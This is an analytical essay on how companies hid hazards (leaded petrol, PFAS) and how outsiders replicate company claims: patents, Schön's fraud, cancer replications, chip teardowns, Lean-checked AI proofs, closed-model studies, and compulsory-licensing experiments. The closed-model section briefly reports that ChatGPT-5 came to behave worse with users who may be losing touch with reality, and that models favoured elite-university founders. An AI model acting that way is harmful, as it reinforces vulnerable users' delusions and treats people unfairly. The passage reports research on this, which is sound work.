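Patterson's method showed that people were heavily contaminated with lead. He thought the contamination was very likely making them ill, but his method did not show this. The evidence came from other researchers' later studies of children, which found effects on mental performance at lower and lower levels of exposure. Kehoe had told the Senate in 1966 that doctors had not seen lead poisoning in young children with less than 80 micrograms per 100 grams of blood. In 1978 the average American child had about 15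 micrograms per decilitre (nearly the same unit), and by the late 1990s, after lead had been removed from petrol, the average was 3.6. Lead was also removed from food cans and paint in those years, so the change in petrol doesn't explain the whole drop.

### What it cost him

Oil companies had been paying for much of Patterson's laboratory, because his colleague Harrison Brown had persuaded them that lead isotopes might help them find oil. By Patterson's account, they stopped when he named petrol as the source of the lead in the oceans, and then pressed the Atomic Energy Commission to stop funding him too. Needleman adds that visitors from Ethyl offered Patterson research money, which he took as an attempt to buy favourable results. Afterwards the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute did not renew his contracts, and some of Caltech's trustees tried to get him fired.

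Most of this comes from Patterson's own recollections about 30 years later, retold by an admirer who also worked on lead. The loss of funding is easier to believe than any particular account of the motives behind it. Patterson was able to keep working because the National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health gave him grants, colleagues elsewhere included him in joint proposals, and his division chairman defended him and raised his pay.

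For about 20 years hardly anyone could check Patterson's snow measurements either, because no other laboratory was clean enough. So he trained visitors from Britain, France, Japan and Australia, some of whom later tested his conclusions with their own samples.

Industry scientists also continued to influence official advice for some time. In 1970 the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) paid the National Academy of Sciences to review airborne lead. The Academy left out Patterson and used consultants from the Kettering Laboratory, DuPont and Ethyl. A DuPont scientist whose earlier papers had called the additive harmless drafted two important sections. The report found no conclusive evidence that ordinary concentrations of lead in the air raised the amount in people's blood. Because of the industry ties, the EPA did not rely on the report when it began to regulate lead, according to *A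 Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead from Gasoline*. American cars were then emitting about 200,000 tons of lead a year.

### What DuPont and 3M knew about PFAS

Companies have used PFAS since the 1940s in non-stick pans, stain-resistant fabrics and firefighting foam. 3M manufactured one of these chemicals, PFOA (also called C8), and DuPont used it to make Teflon at its Washington Works plant in West Virginia. DuPont, which had done much of the early research on polymers, also had its own toxicology laboratory, Haskell.

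For *The Devil they Knew* (2023), Gaber, Bero and Woodruff read 39 internal documents from the two companies, dated 1961 to 2006. They sorted their findings under six tactics that earlier research had identified in tobacco and other industries, such as suppressing unfavourable results. For comparison, they searched the medical database PubMed for papers on the toxicity of these chemicals published up to 2002. Only 66 of the 595 papers they found dated from before 1980.

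In 1961 DuPont's chief of toxicology reported that Teflon materials enlarged the livers of rats at low doses, and advised staff to handle them "with extreme care". By 1970 DuPont's Haskell Laboratory had found C8 highly toxic when inhaled and moderately toxic when swallowed. In 1979 it reported that two dogs had died after a single dose of a closely related salt. In 1978 a company doctor found that Teflon workers showed signs of liver trouble unusually often. DuPont had the samples retested by two laboratories that defined "normal" differently, used the more permissive definition, and decided there was no conclusive evidence of a problem.

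The clearest case of silence concerns pregnancy. Around 1980 DuPont asked about eight recent pregnancies among workers exposed to C8 and learned that two of the babies had eye or face defects. About 3 per cent of American babies have a serious birth defect, so the chance of two or more in eight is about 2 per cent. Eight pregnancies are too few to prove a link, but 3M had also seen eye defects in the offspring of exposed rats. DuPont moved women away from C8, but in 1981 it told employees that it knew of no evidence that C8 had caused birth defects at the company.

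The study's abstract gives the companies a 40-year lead over the public, while its results section gives at least 21 years. The longer figure seems to run from the toxicity findings of 1970 to 2011, when independent scientists linked C8 to human diseases including kidney cancer. It therefore compares high doses in animals with illness in people. In the 1980s, journals published animal studies showing liver damage and tumours, and 3M's medical director reported fluorochemicals in workers' blood in 1980. Two decades is the fairer figure for animal evidence of harm. Even that could be a little high, because the study's PubMed search left out "PFCs", the usual name for these chemicals before about 2015, and may have missed some early papers.

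Gaber and colleagues found evidence of four of the six tactics. They found no examples in the archive of the companies sending favourable research to policymakers, and judged that it contained no examples of the companies funding such research. The main tactic was not publishing. But all six tactics were forms of misconduct, so the analysis could not record good conduct. Both companies did send the EPA some unfavourable results in 2003, when they were already under legal pressure.

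### How the documents came out

Robert Bilott, a lawyer, obtained the 39 documents by suing DuPont. In American lawsuits, each side can demand relevant documents from the other through a process called discovery. Bilott filed his first case in 1998 for a landowner named Tennant, whose property DuPont had contaminated with sludge containing PFOA, and the case was settled in 2001. Under the settlement of a second case, filed for local residents, DuPont paid for an independent science panel, which produced the 2011 findings on human disease. The lawsuits therefore led to new research as well as exposing old research. In 2017, DuPont and its former subsidiary Chemours agreed to pay $670.7 million to settle more than 3,500 injury claims.

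All this took a long time. The earliest document was already 37 years old when Bilott filed the first case, and the panel began to report 13 years after that. Lawsuits also reveal only certain kinds of hazard. Somebody has to suffer a harm serious enough to sue over, trace it to one company, and find a lawyer who can afford years of work. Tennant's land was an unusually clear case. But nearly everyone breathed the exhaust from leaded petrol, so no parent could have shown that it had lowered a particular child's test score by a few points.

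Papers are also available only if the companies kept them, and one DuPont document from 1994 records that executives wanted it destroyed. Lawyers then look for papers that help their client, and many settlements keep the rest secret. The 39 documents are good evidence of what particular people knew, but not a fair sample of what two large companies wrote over 45 years.

### How common concealment is

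People hear about hazards that a company hid and somebody exposed, but rarely about those that a company reported and fixed, or those that are still hidden. It is therefore almost impossible to estimate from scandals how often companies conceal the hazards they find. Suppose ten cases of concealment have come to light. If outsiders eventually discover nine in ten cases, there have been about 11 in all, but if they discover one in ten, there have been 100. If companies promptly reported somewhere between 50 and 5,000 other hazards, they concealed anything from 0.2 to 67 per cent of those they found.

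The well-documented cases of leaded petrol and PFAS show how a danger can stay hidden when the manufacturer does most of the research, but neither is evidence that most companies behave this way.

Some manufacturers have reported hazards quickly. In January 1974 the chemical company B.F. Goodrich told the government that workers at its plant in Louisville, Kentucky, had died of a very rare liver cancer after working with vinyl chloride, the raw material of PVC plastic. Regulators cut the permitted exposure from 500 parts per million to 1 within about a year. But American manufacturers, including Goodrich, had known for about a year that an Italian scientist had found the same cancer in rats, and had agreed to keep his results confidential. Several cases of a rare cancer at one plant were also much harder to keep quiet than enlarged livers in rats.

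Since 1977, section 8(e) of the US Toxic Substances Control Act has required companies to tell the EPA immediately if they learn that a chemical may pose a "substantial risk" to health or the environment. EPA's *TSCA Section 8(e) Reporting Guide* (1991) includes an index of the agency's assessments of the reports companies have sent. Few people outside the field have heard of any of these reports. The number of reports can't show what share of known hazards companies reported, because nobody has a list of the hazards they knew about but didn't report.

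The closest thing to a check came in 1991. Companies had complained that the fines for late reporting were so high that they were afraid to search their files for old studies. EPA (1991) responded with a one-time programme that encouraged them to search voluntarily, and they handed over more than 10,000 studies. Some were probably trivial, since participating companies had every reason to send in anything doubtful, but it is still hard to believe that companies had usually reported promptly.

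DuPont did not use the opportunity to report its findings on pregnancy. The EPA took action against the company in 2004, and DuPont settled for a $10.25 million penalty, then the largest of its kind the agency had won, plus $6.2 million for environmental projects. The settlement equaled about six days' revenue from products that depended on PFOA.

Larger fines might have made companies report more of what they knew, but they would also have given companies a reason to test less, because Section 8(e) covers only information a company already has. The rest of the law did little to make up for this. The US Government Accountability Office's *Chemical Regulation* found in 2005 that the law generally left the EPA with the cost and work of obtaining data on chemicals already in use. The EPA also could not share much of the information it received, because companies had marked it confidential. In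 2016 Congress amended the law to let the EPA order companies to run tests and required the EPA to review new chemicals before they go on sale, though a manufacturer still doesn't have to submit a standard set of safety tests first.

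## What outsiders need to replicate a company's result

Outsiders who try to repeat a company's result may lack the practical skill, the original data, the product itself or even the name of the study. Hardly anyone could repeat Clair Patterson's lead measurements until he taught visitors to run a laboratory as clean as his. Outsiders often need similar teaching from a company, which may not want to provide it.

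### Know-how: ammonia from German patents

In 1908 the chemist Fritz Haber offered BASF a way to make ammonia, the raw material for nitrogen fertiliser and explosives, by combining nitrogen with hydrogen under high pressure. Carl Bosch, who turned the method into an industrial process, recalled in his Nobel lecture that BASF was interested because Haber had found that osmium and uranium made the reaction work at a far lower temperature than earlier catalysts (Bosch, 1932). BASF opened its first ammonia plant at Oppau in 1913, and a year later the plant was making 40 tons a day, according to DPMA, the German patent office.

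The US government seized German patents during the First World War, and American companies could get licences to use them. A patent should describe an invention well enough for a skilled person to carry it out. Williams Haynes, a historian of the American chemical industry, later wrote that BASF's patents gave the apparatus, temperatures and pressures in detail but avoided particulars of the catalysts. Today in Science History reproduces an American patent on the ammonia process that recommends asbestos containing 10 per cent osmium as the catalyst, preferably at 100 to 200 atmospheres. Osmium works, but it is one of the rarest metals on Earth, so no large industry could depend on it. BASF's chemists tested thousands of mixtures before settling on iron with small amounts of other oxides.

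The reactor was just as hard to copy. Hot hydrogen under pressure draws the carbon out of ordinary steel and makes it brittle, so Bosch's early reactors burst. He lined a steel shell with soft iron and drilled small holes in the shell to let out hydrogen that leaked through the lining. An engineer who understood this design still had to find the right steel, forge it and seal it. The gases also had to be very pure, because traces of sulphur ruin the catalyst.

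*First Steps* (Travis, 2021) describes how American companies caught up. The General Chemical Company studied the literature and patent applications, developed a similar process and built a pilot plant in 1915 and 1916. Government-supported wartime work on this process failed, but by 1919 the company's chemists had found a suitable steel and a better catalyst.

That year American officers visited Oppau, then under French occupation, and took catalyst samples, probably in secret. Investigators from the British firm Brunner, Mond also took samples. The firm shared technical information with the American company Solvay Process, which was building an ammonia plant with General Chemical in Syracuse, New York. The plant started up in August 1921 with a capacity of nine tons a day, less than a quarter of Oppau's output in 1914.

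The US government opened its own Fixed Nitrogen Research Laboratory in March 1919. Its chemists had the German patents and samples from Oppau, but still took more than five years to solve most of the problems. From 1924 the laboratory gave its results to any company that wanted them. Its staff supervised construction of the first commercial plant to use those results, in Seattle. Many of its chemists later worked in the industry.

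Other companies bought the know-how. The Niagara Ammonia Company used a process invented by the Italian chemist Luigi Casale and imported the reactors and compressors from Italy. Its directors approved a licence for the German patents only as a defence against lawsuits. Even with Italian equipment and an Italian engineer on site, the company's first ammonia in 1924 contained three or four times as much water and foreign gas as refrigeration companies would accept. The Syracuse plant had earlier had the same trouble.

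Missing know-how caused part of the delay, but American companies also had less reason to hurry than European ones because the United States already had plenty of nitrogen from coking ovens and Chilean nitrate. The companies that did try needed samples, experienced people or working equipment as well as the patents. Arora and colleagues found the same with DuPont and rayon.

### Raw data and samples: Jan Hendrik Schön

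Missing know-how can also make fraud harder to detect. Between 2000 and 2002 Jan Hendrik Schön, a physicist at Lucent's Bell Labs, reported that he could make poorly conducting crystals behave like metals or even superconductors. He said he had covered a crystal with a thin layer of aluminium oxide, put an electrode on top and applied a high voltage. The voltage was meant to draw enough electric charge to the crystal's surface, as in an ordinary transistor, to change how the crystal conducted. He also reported transistors made from a single layer of molecules. *Nature* and *Science* published many of these results.

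Other researchers tried to repeat Schön's Bell Labs results and failed. During the inquiry, Physics Today's *Bell Labs Convenes Committee to Investigate Questions of Scientific Misconduct* reported that their oxide layers broke down at high voltage and that they wondered how his had survived. Schön had made his layers on a machine at the University of Konstanz in Germany, where he had been a graduate student, so other physicists could attribute their failures to lacking his machine or his skill.

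Even ten failed attempts to replicate a result would not prove that it was false. If a real effect were so hard to produce that a good laboratory had only a one in five chance of success, the chance that ten laboratories would all fail is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. Meanwhile, people kept spending time and money on the Bell Labs findings. Arthur Ramirez of Los Alamos National Laboratory had built a research programme on them, Weiss reported in *Science News*.

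Physicists found the fraud by reading the papers. In spring 2002 several of them, including Lydia Sohn of Princeton and Paul McEuen of Cornell, noticed that graphs of data from different devices matched, down to the small random fluctuations called noise. Two separate measurements never have identical noise, so at least one of each pair of graphs had to be wrong.

In late May Bell Labs appointed a committee of three university professors, one of its own scientists and one from Agere Systems, a company spun off from Lucent. *Report of the Investigation Committee on the Possibility of Scientific Misconduct* (Beasley, Datta and colleagues, 2002) examined 24 allegations about 25 papers and found misconduct in 16 of the allegations. It called six of the other eight "troubling" but unproven, according to Physics Today's *Investigation Finds That One Lucent Physicist Engaged in Scientific Misconduct*.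 Schön had used the same data for different materials and presented curves from mathematical formulas as measurements.

The committee could not check the original evidence. Schön had kept no proper laboratory records and had deleted his raw data files. He said his old computer was short of memory, Physics World reported. He had also damaged or thrown away his devices. He admitted mistakes but insisted he had seen the effects. In Study 329, by contrast, GSK still had the patients' forms, so outsiders could reanalyse the trial two decades later.

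Beasley and colleagues cleared Schön's roughly 20 co-authors of misconduct, but none of them had watched the most important measurements. Some had supplied crystals or ideas and then trusted the graphs he gave them. The journals' reviewers judged the finished graphs without seeing the raw data, and Bell Labs had not made sure that its most celebrated young physicist kept a notebook. The co-authors, the reviewers or Bell Labs could have asked for the raw files in 2000. Bell Labs did respond well once the accusations were public. It chose a committee with a majority of outsiders, published the 127-page report and dismissed Schön.

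### Naming the papers: cancer research at Amgen and Bayer

In cancer research, companies have checked published results. Drug companies often begin a project with a university's discovery, and they need to know whether it is true before they spend millions on it. In 2012 Glenn Begley, who had led cancer research at Amgen, and Lee Ellis reported that Amgen's scientists had tried to confirm 53 landmark papers and succeeded with six. A year earlier Florian Prinz and colleagues had reviewed 67 projects at Bayer, most of them on cancer, and found that Bayer's results fully matched the published ones in only 20 to 25 per cent.

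Neither company named the papers or published its experiments in full. Begley and Ellis explained that some of the original researchers had agreed to help only if Amgen promised not to disclose conflicting results. Without the names and full experiments, other scientists couldn't tell which findings to stop relying on, the original researchers couldn't point out mistakes in Amgen's work, and nobody could replicate Amgen's finding that cancer research often fails to replicate. In 2016 the company published three failed replications in full, but they were about diabetes and brain disease.

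The nonprofit Center for Open Science ran the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology with a company that arranged the laboratory work. The project did name the papers it examined, and it published its plans before the experiments began and its data afterwards. Timothy Errington and colleagues planned to repeat 193 experiments from 53 papers (coincidentally the same number of papers as Amgen). By 2021 they had completed 50 experiments from 23 papers.

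The project's researchers had to leave out the other experiments largely because they could not get the details or make the methods work. None of the 193 experiments was described fully enough to repeat without asking the original researchers, who gave no help or did not reply for about a third of them. Of the reported effects that the project retested, 40 per cent succeeded on most of its tests, and the typical effect was 85 per cent smaller than the original.

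The project's 40 per cent isn't comparable with Amgen's six in 53, because the project had several published tests of success, while Amgen did not show how it had judged each paper. Because the project was open, the original researchers could also respond. When it failed to replicate a study of a peptide meant to help drugs enter tumours, the peptide's inventor, Erkki Ruoslahti, replied that several other laboratories had confirmed the finding. Readers could look up those papers and decide whether the replication was at fault.

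### The product itself: opening a chip

Outsiders don't need a company's permission to examine something they can buy. To study a chip, analysts dissolve its packaging in acid, remove the layers one at a time and photograph each under a microscope so they can trace the circuits. They also cut through the chip to measure its parts and identify the materials. A 1984 American law on chip designs expressly allows people to copy a layout to study it.

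In 2023 the Canadian firm TechInsights opened the processor in Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone. It concluded that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC had made the chip with a 7-nanometre-class process, which was more advanced than American export controls were supposed to allow. Neither Huawei nor SMIC had announced this, but TechInsights could establish it by examining a phone bought in a shop.

The photographs could not show how SMIC had made the chip, what it cost or how many chips the factory had to throw away. A leading manufacturing process has roughly a thousand steps, and many of the temperatures, gas mixtures and timings leave no visible trace. Small differences at each step add up. If each of 1,000 steps leaves 99.99 per cent of the chips intact, about 90 per cent work at the end, but if each leaves 99.9 per cent intact, about 37 per cent do. Working chips from two factories with these different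 yields could look the same under a microscope.

Even manufacturers can't always write down everything their own processes depend on. When Intel moves a process to another of its factories, it follows a policy called "Copy Exactly!" of matching the original equipment and settings as closely as it can, because its engineers can't be sure which differences matter.

Open-weight AI models, whose developers let anyone download the numbers that make up the trained model, are a little like chips in this respect. Researchers can inspect such a model and keep the same copy for years. But its weights don't reveal how the developer trained it or on what data.

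### Proofs that a computer can check

A mathematical proof can contain everything needed to check it. In Lean, a programming language for proofs, a small program checks that every step follows from earlier ones. The check is the same whether a student, a professor or an AI model wrote the proof.

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem by showing that the equations of fluid flow can break down. The company published the proof in Lean as well as in an ordinary paper. Anyone can check the Lean version, but only organisations with similar budgets could produce such a result, as The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* pointed out.

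People still have to check that the formal statement means what its authors say it means. If someone wrongly defined "prime" so that every odd number counted as prime, Lean would accept a short proof that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. That is a famous open problem, but the statement in the file would be a different and trivial one. *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) describes one safeguard, in which reviewers compared each formal statement with its mathematical source separately from checking the proof.

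Even the best-known results carry this danger. In October OpenAI announced a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the force that holds atomic nuclei together, exists as a well-defined mathematical theory. It gave the proof to five outside physicists and mathematicians, who kept it private while they checked it. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) reported that the formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to show that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. The experts wrote stronger tests, which OpenAI's submission passed, and they could do all of this without the model that had found the proof.

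Proofs in ordinary prose are less reliable than proofs checked in Lean. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) used an AI system without a formal proof checker to review 11 OpenAI preprints and reported significant mistakes in every one. Such mistakes may be repairable, and they don't affect a proof that has passed Lean's checks. OpenAI describes the manuscripts behind its October results as "a form of raw research data" in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*.

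Lean can't check where an idea came from. By comparing the proof with published papers, Douglas and colleagues also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work on which its Yang–Mills construction rests. The origin of the Navier–Stokes proof is harder to establish. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had been working on the problem with Levent Alpöge and had put their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. He asked OpenAI whether it had trained the model on those sessions and says he got no answer, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *AI May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem*, though he says he isn't accusing anyone. OpenAI denies that its researchers or AI agents saw the work beforehand, but outsiders can't check this without the company's training records.

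OpenAI's announcement claimed that the theorem is true and that its model found the proof. The second claim is about an experiment, and to repeat it, outsiders would need the model, its instructions, a record of any human help and the number of problems on which it had failed. If a company publishes only its successes, readers have to guess how often the model succeeds, much as they had to guess how well drugs worked when drug companies left failed trials unpublished.

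### Experiments on closed AI models

Most research on AI models is experimental. A researcher sends a model a set of questions, often thousands of times, and analyses the answers. If the model is closed, the researcher can only send inputs and read outputs through the developer's service, which is called black-box access. Anyone repeating the study needs the same questions, settings and model, and only the developer can supply a closed model.

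In *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (2025), Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues tried to reproduce studies that used OpenAI's models. They collected 85 papers on language models from two 2024 software engineering conferences. Of the 69 that used OpenAI's models, 18 seemed to come with the necessary code and data, but the team could get only five to run. They repeated these five up to 30 times each, partly reproducing two and fully reproducing none.

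In one of the five studies, GPT-4 correctly translated 79.9 per cent of a set of Python programs into other languages. Angermeir and colleagues ran the test 15 times and never got above 56 per cent. The original paper did not specify which version of GPT-4 was used, so the difference could have come from the model, the software around it or an error in either study.

Researchers, rather than OpenAI, were responsible for most of the failures. Fifty of the 85 papers lacked usable code or data, and eight did not name the model. Researchers can fix those problems by being more careful, but they cannot control the withdrawal of models, which affected at least four of the 18 studies.

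How soon developers withdraw models is easier to measure. Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, looked at 5,242 biomedical papers and found 8,931 uses of a named model. About 42 per cent of those uses involved a model that the developer had withdrawn by the time the paper appeared or was due to withdraw within two years. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.5 in June 2024 and withdrew it in October 2025, and a third of the 172 papers that used it came out after its withdrawal. The researchers compared dates and did not try to repeat any experiments. Some withdrawal dates were still in the future, and developers can change them.

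A finding may still replicate after the models it was based on have been retired or changed. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) asked models three times over 13 months whether to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in name and university. Of the four models in the first round, two had been retired a year later and one was no longer available through the same service. The fourth was still available under its old name, but its preference for founders from elite universities had shrunk by about a fifth. Every model in every round showed some such preference, so the general conclusion held up, but an estimate of the exact size of the bias in a particular model would have been wrong within a year.

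Companies can also change a model without changing its name. In August 2025 a test called SpiralBench measured how chatbots behave in long conversations with users who may be losing touch with reality. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) repeated the test in October. GPT-4o behaved about as before, but the balance of good and bad behaviour in ChatGPT-5 had reversed. Because GPT-4o's results were stable, a change in ChatGPT-5 seems a more likely cause than a difference in how the two teams ran the test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) explains that OpenAI could reassign the name used for ChatGPT-5 to updated versions.

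Researchers can often request a dated version of a model, and OpenAI says it doesn't change these versions in ways that affect their answers. There is some evidence against this. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) used a dated version of GPT-4o to judge other AI agents and measured how strongly the judge influenced them. The influence averaged 1.18 over eight runs in May 2026 and was exactly zero in all eight runs in June. According to the paper, a silent update is the only plausible explanation. But a fault in the test software could also produce eight exact zeros, and nobody outside OpenAI can rule out either explanation.

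A developer can change how its servers run a model without changing the model's weights. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that a model reasoned before answering 59 per cent of the time in June, and every time in the closest setup available in August. But some variation is normal. According to *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025), even open models on a researcher's own computer don't always give the same answers with identical settings. A fair replication therefore compares averages over many runs.

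Outsiders face a different problem when a company doesn't disclose how it trained a model, and keeping old versions available would not solve it. If a model does well on a test, it may have the skill being tested, or its training data may have included the answers. Outsiders can look for signs of memorised answers, but they can't search the training data. If a developer reports that a new training method made its model safer, outsiders can at best try the method on a smaller open model, which may respond differently.

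| What a replicator needs | Case | Whether AI developers now supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Know-how | American companies with German ammonia patents | Rarely for leading models; most developers withhold their training code |
| Raw data and samples | Schön at Bell Labs | Users can save a model's answers, but developers seldom release training data or full records of their own tests |
| The name and details of what was checked | Amgen and Bayer, compared with the Reproducibility Project | Partly; published test results usually name the model but often leave out the questions or settings |
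| The product itself | Chips opened under a microscope | Yes for open-weight models; closed models allow only inputs and outputs |
| A result that can be checked on its own | OpenAI's proofs in Lean | Yes for the theorem, but not for how the model found it |
| A version that stays the same | Studies of closed AI models | Only for a time; Facchini found promised notice periods of zero to six months |

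## What happened when the terms for using company technology changed

Natural experiments give better evidence of how much company control holds outsiders back than comparisons between open and closed fields, because those fields also differ in many other ways. In a natural experiment, an outside event changes conditions for one group but not for a similar one, so researchers can compare the two before and after. A court settlement, a world war, an agreement over laboratory mice and a race to sequence the human genome each changed the terms for using some technologies but not similar ones.

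Most of these studies count how often outsiders built on earlier work, because citations record this. Checks of a company's claims leave much less of a record, so there is less evidence about them.

### AT&T's free patents

The Defense Department, which relied on Bell Labs, lobbied against separating AT&T from its manufacturing arm, Western Electric. The government's 1949 lawsuit against AT&T ended in January 1956 with a milder settlement, called a consent decree. AT&T had to license its 7,820 existing patents, 1.3 per cent of all US patents in force, free of charge to almost anyone who asked. Such a requirement is called compulsory licensing. AT&T could still charge reasonable royalties on later patents. The decree also barred it from every business except telecommunications.

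Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, measured the effect by counting how often other companies' new patents cited AT&T's, which inventors still had to cite even when they could use them for free. The study matched 4,533 patents that AT&T had obtained before the lawsuit with 70,180 patents from other owners that came out in the same years, belonged to the same technology classes, and had the same number of citations up to 1949.

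Patents receive fewer citations as they age, so the study tested whether citations to AT&T's patents fell more slowly than citations to comparison patents. Between 1949 and 1954, other companies cited every 1,000 AT&T patents about 179 times a year and every 1,000 comparison patents about 183 times. Between 1955 and 1960, the figures were 135 and 119. If the AT&T figure had fallen by 64, as the comparison figure did, it would have dropped to 115. It was 20 higher than that, which gives the study's estimate of a 17 per cent increase. The standard error implies a range of roughly 7 to 28 per cent.

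In the published version of their study, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) again found a lasting increase in innovation. The American Economic Association's *Antitrust and innovation* (2021) reports that they valued the additional patents at up to $5.8 billion, almost the same as in the working paper. This figure is an upper limit because it assumes that nobody would have made these inventions without AT&T's patents.

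Small, young firms and individual inventors produced about 70 per cent of the increase. Their citations rose by 32 per cent, compared with about 6 per cent for everyone else. Before the decree, AT&T had charged royalties of 1 to 6 per cent of the selling price. It charged lower rates to companies that could offer their own patents in exchange, but new firms usually had none.

The decree also barred AT&T from ever entering the start-ups' industries, which could have encouraged these companies even without the free patents. One check suggests the patents did matter. General Electric, RCA, Westinghouse and ITT already had patent-sharing agreements with AT&T, so the decree gave them no new access, and their citations to AT&T's patents did not increase. But these were all large companies, and the ban would have mattered most to small ones, so the check doesn't fully separate the two explanations.

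For the transistor, the price of a licence seems to have mattered less than being able to get one. AT&T started licensing the transistor in 1952, the same year it held its course for engineers. From 1953, other companies' citations to 204 patents by the transistor's inventors and their collaborators rose by about 52 per cent, but they did not rise much further when the royalties fell to zero in 1956. *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies* (Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger, 2022) concludes that the licences and the teaching both helped the transistor spread. The 52 per cent may overstate their effect, since AT&T could have chosen to license the transistor because it expected others to improve it.

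### Why telephones were the exception

About 42 per cent of the free patents were most useful for making telephone equipment, the industry the government had sued over. Yet almost all the additional citations came from patents outside telecommunications.

AT&T still owned the local companies that served most American telephone users. These companies bought their equipment from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else. A rival could now use AT&T's patents for free but had hardly any customers. One witness told Congress that permission to make the equipment was useless without a market for it.

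This exception shows that opening up a company's patents may achieve little while the company controls something else that outsiders need. A researcher who looked only at telephones might have concluded that AT&T's patents had never held anyone back. Another possible explanation is that telephone technology offered fewer openings for new inventions in the late 1950s, but AT&T's own patenting in the field showed no sign of slowing.

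The break-up of AT&T in 1984 provides a second test, because it freed the local telephone companies to buy equipment from anyone. Western Electric's share of their equipment purchases fell from 92 per cent in 1982 to 58 per cent in 1986. The number of American companies making telephone equipment rose from 259 in 1982 to 403 in 1987.

Watzinger and Schnitzer (2022), in *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation*, compared technologies in which AT&T had been active with similar ones in which it had not. After the break-up, American inventors' patents in AT&T's fields rose by 19 per cent (margin of error 7 to 31 per cent) relative to the others, or about 1,065 patents a year. The new patents also covered a wider range of techniques. Patent law and telephone regulation were changing at about the same time, but Watzinger and Schnitzer think these changes are unlikely to explain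 the result. Together, the two studies are good evidence that AT&T's control of its customers had been the main obstacle to innovation in telecommunications.

### German chemical patents

The German patents that the United States seized in the First World War covered far more than ammonia. Although they had not been enough to make ammonia, they helped American chemists over a longer period.

The government confiscated more than 4,500 enemy-owned chemical patents. From 1919 to 1926 a new body, the Chemical Foundation, licensed 727 of them to 326 American firms at less than the market price. *Compulsory Licensing* (Moser and Voena, 2012) covers 7,248 narrow subclasses of chemical patents, of which 336 contained at least one licensed patent. It compares how many patents American inventors obtained between 1875 and 1939 in subclasses with and without licensed patents. This helps separate the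 effect of licensing from the effects of tariffs and better scientific training, which helped American chemistry in all these subclasses.

After the seizure, American inventors obtained about 0.15 more patents a year in each subclass with a licence than in the others. The average subclass produced 0.62 a year, so this is an increase of 20 to 25 per cent.

The increase first became statistically significant in 1927 and was largest after 1931, about a decade after the Foundation had granted most of the licences. American chemists had to learn to make the products before they could improve on them, and the patents did not contain everything they needed to know. In a 1923 court case, a chemist with degrees from Yale and Columbia tried to make a gout drug from the confiscated patents and failed. DuPont's record also suggests that firms learned by making things, since the licences it took had about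 four times as much effect on its own patenting as the licences other firms took.

The main weakness is that American firms chose which patents to license. They may have picked fields where they expected demand to grow, and where they would have invented more anyway. Moser and Voena therefore repeated the analysis using all the enemy patents available for licensing, and the effect was only slightly smaller. They also found no increase in patenting in the same subclasses by French inventors, who could not get these licences.

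### DuPont's mice

In the 1980s researchers at Harvard engineered a mouse that readily developed cancer. DuPont, which had funded some of the work, obtained exclusive rights to the patents on the mouse. It also owned Cre-lox, a method one of its scientists had invented for switching off a chosen gene in a chosen part of a mouse's body. University researchers could use these mice only on DuPont's terms, which restricted sharing them with colleagues, required reports on the research and gave DuPont a claim on any resulting product.

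The NIH negotiated easier terms in the late 1990s. Academic researchers could now use the mice and pass them on for non-commercial work without paying DuPont or giving it a share of later discoveries. Companies still needed a commercial licence.

In *Of Mice and Academics*, Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2016) linked engineered mice to the papers that first described them, then compared later research using mice covered by the NIH agreements with later research using other engineered mice. An earlier version of the study found a significant increase in later research on the covered mice, mainly because researchers explored more varied questions. The final version also found that more researchers started using these mice.

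Researchers could easily miss these results if they counted only the total number of papers. The laboratories that had already accepted DuPont's terms could have continued the same experiments, but they would not have tried everything that newcomers thought of. Newcomers are especially useful for scrutinizing existing results because they have less invested in them.

The study can't show which of the old terms did the most harm, because the agreements changed several at once. The NIH also had the most reason to negotiate over the mice that scientists most wanted to use, and interest in those mice might have grown faster than interest in others even without the agreements.

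### Genes that Celera sequenced first

Around 2000, the company Celera and the publicly funded Human Genome Project were racing to sequence the human genome. The public project put its data online for anyone to use, while Celera sold access to its database. After Celera published its sequence in 2001, it let academic researchers see the data for free but not redistribute it. Anyone who wanted to use the data commercially had to negotiate a licence. These terms applied to a gene for up to two years, until the public project had sequenced it too.

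Williams (2013), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, compared the genes that Celera had sequenced first with genes that had been free from the start. She measured later scientific research on each gene, such as papers linking it to a disease or trait, and product development, such as diagnostic tests that used it. Celera's terms reduced both by about 20 to 30 per cent, and Celera's genes did not catch up after the terms ended. This may be because research builds on earlier research, so scientists who already knew something about a free gene had a better starting point for the next study.

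Celera's genes may have been less interesting to begin with, since the public project had probably reached some of the best-known genes early. Williams partly addressed this by comparing genes from the same year and following the same genes before and after they became free.

A more basic problem is that some scientists may have moved from Celera's genes to free ones. Suppose a Celera gene and a free gene would each have attracted 100 studies, but scientists move 12 of them from the first to the second because of Celera's terms. Celera's gene then has 88 studies, 21 per cent fewer than the free gene's 112, but the total is still 200. The 20 to 30 per cent therefore measures how much the terms affected the choice of genes, and the loss to science as a whole was probably smaller. The same problem can arise in the other comparisons, though Watzinger and colleagues looked for signs of it among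 AT&T's patents and found none.

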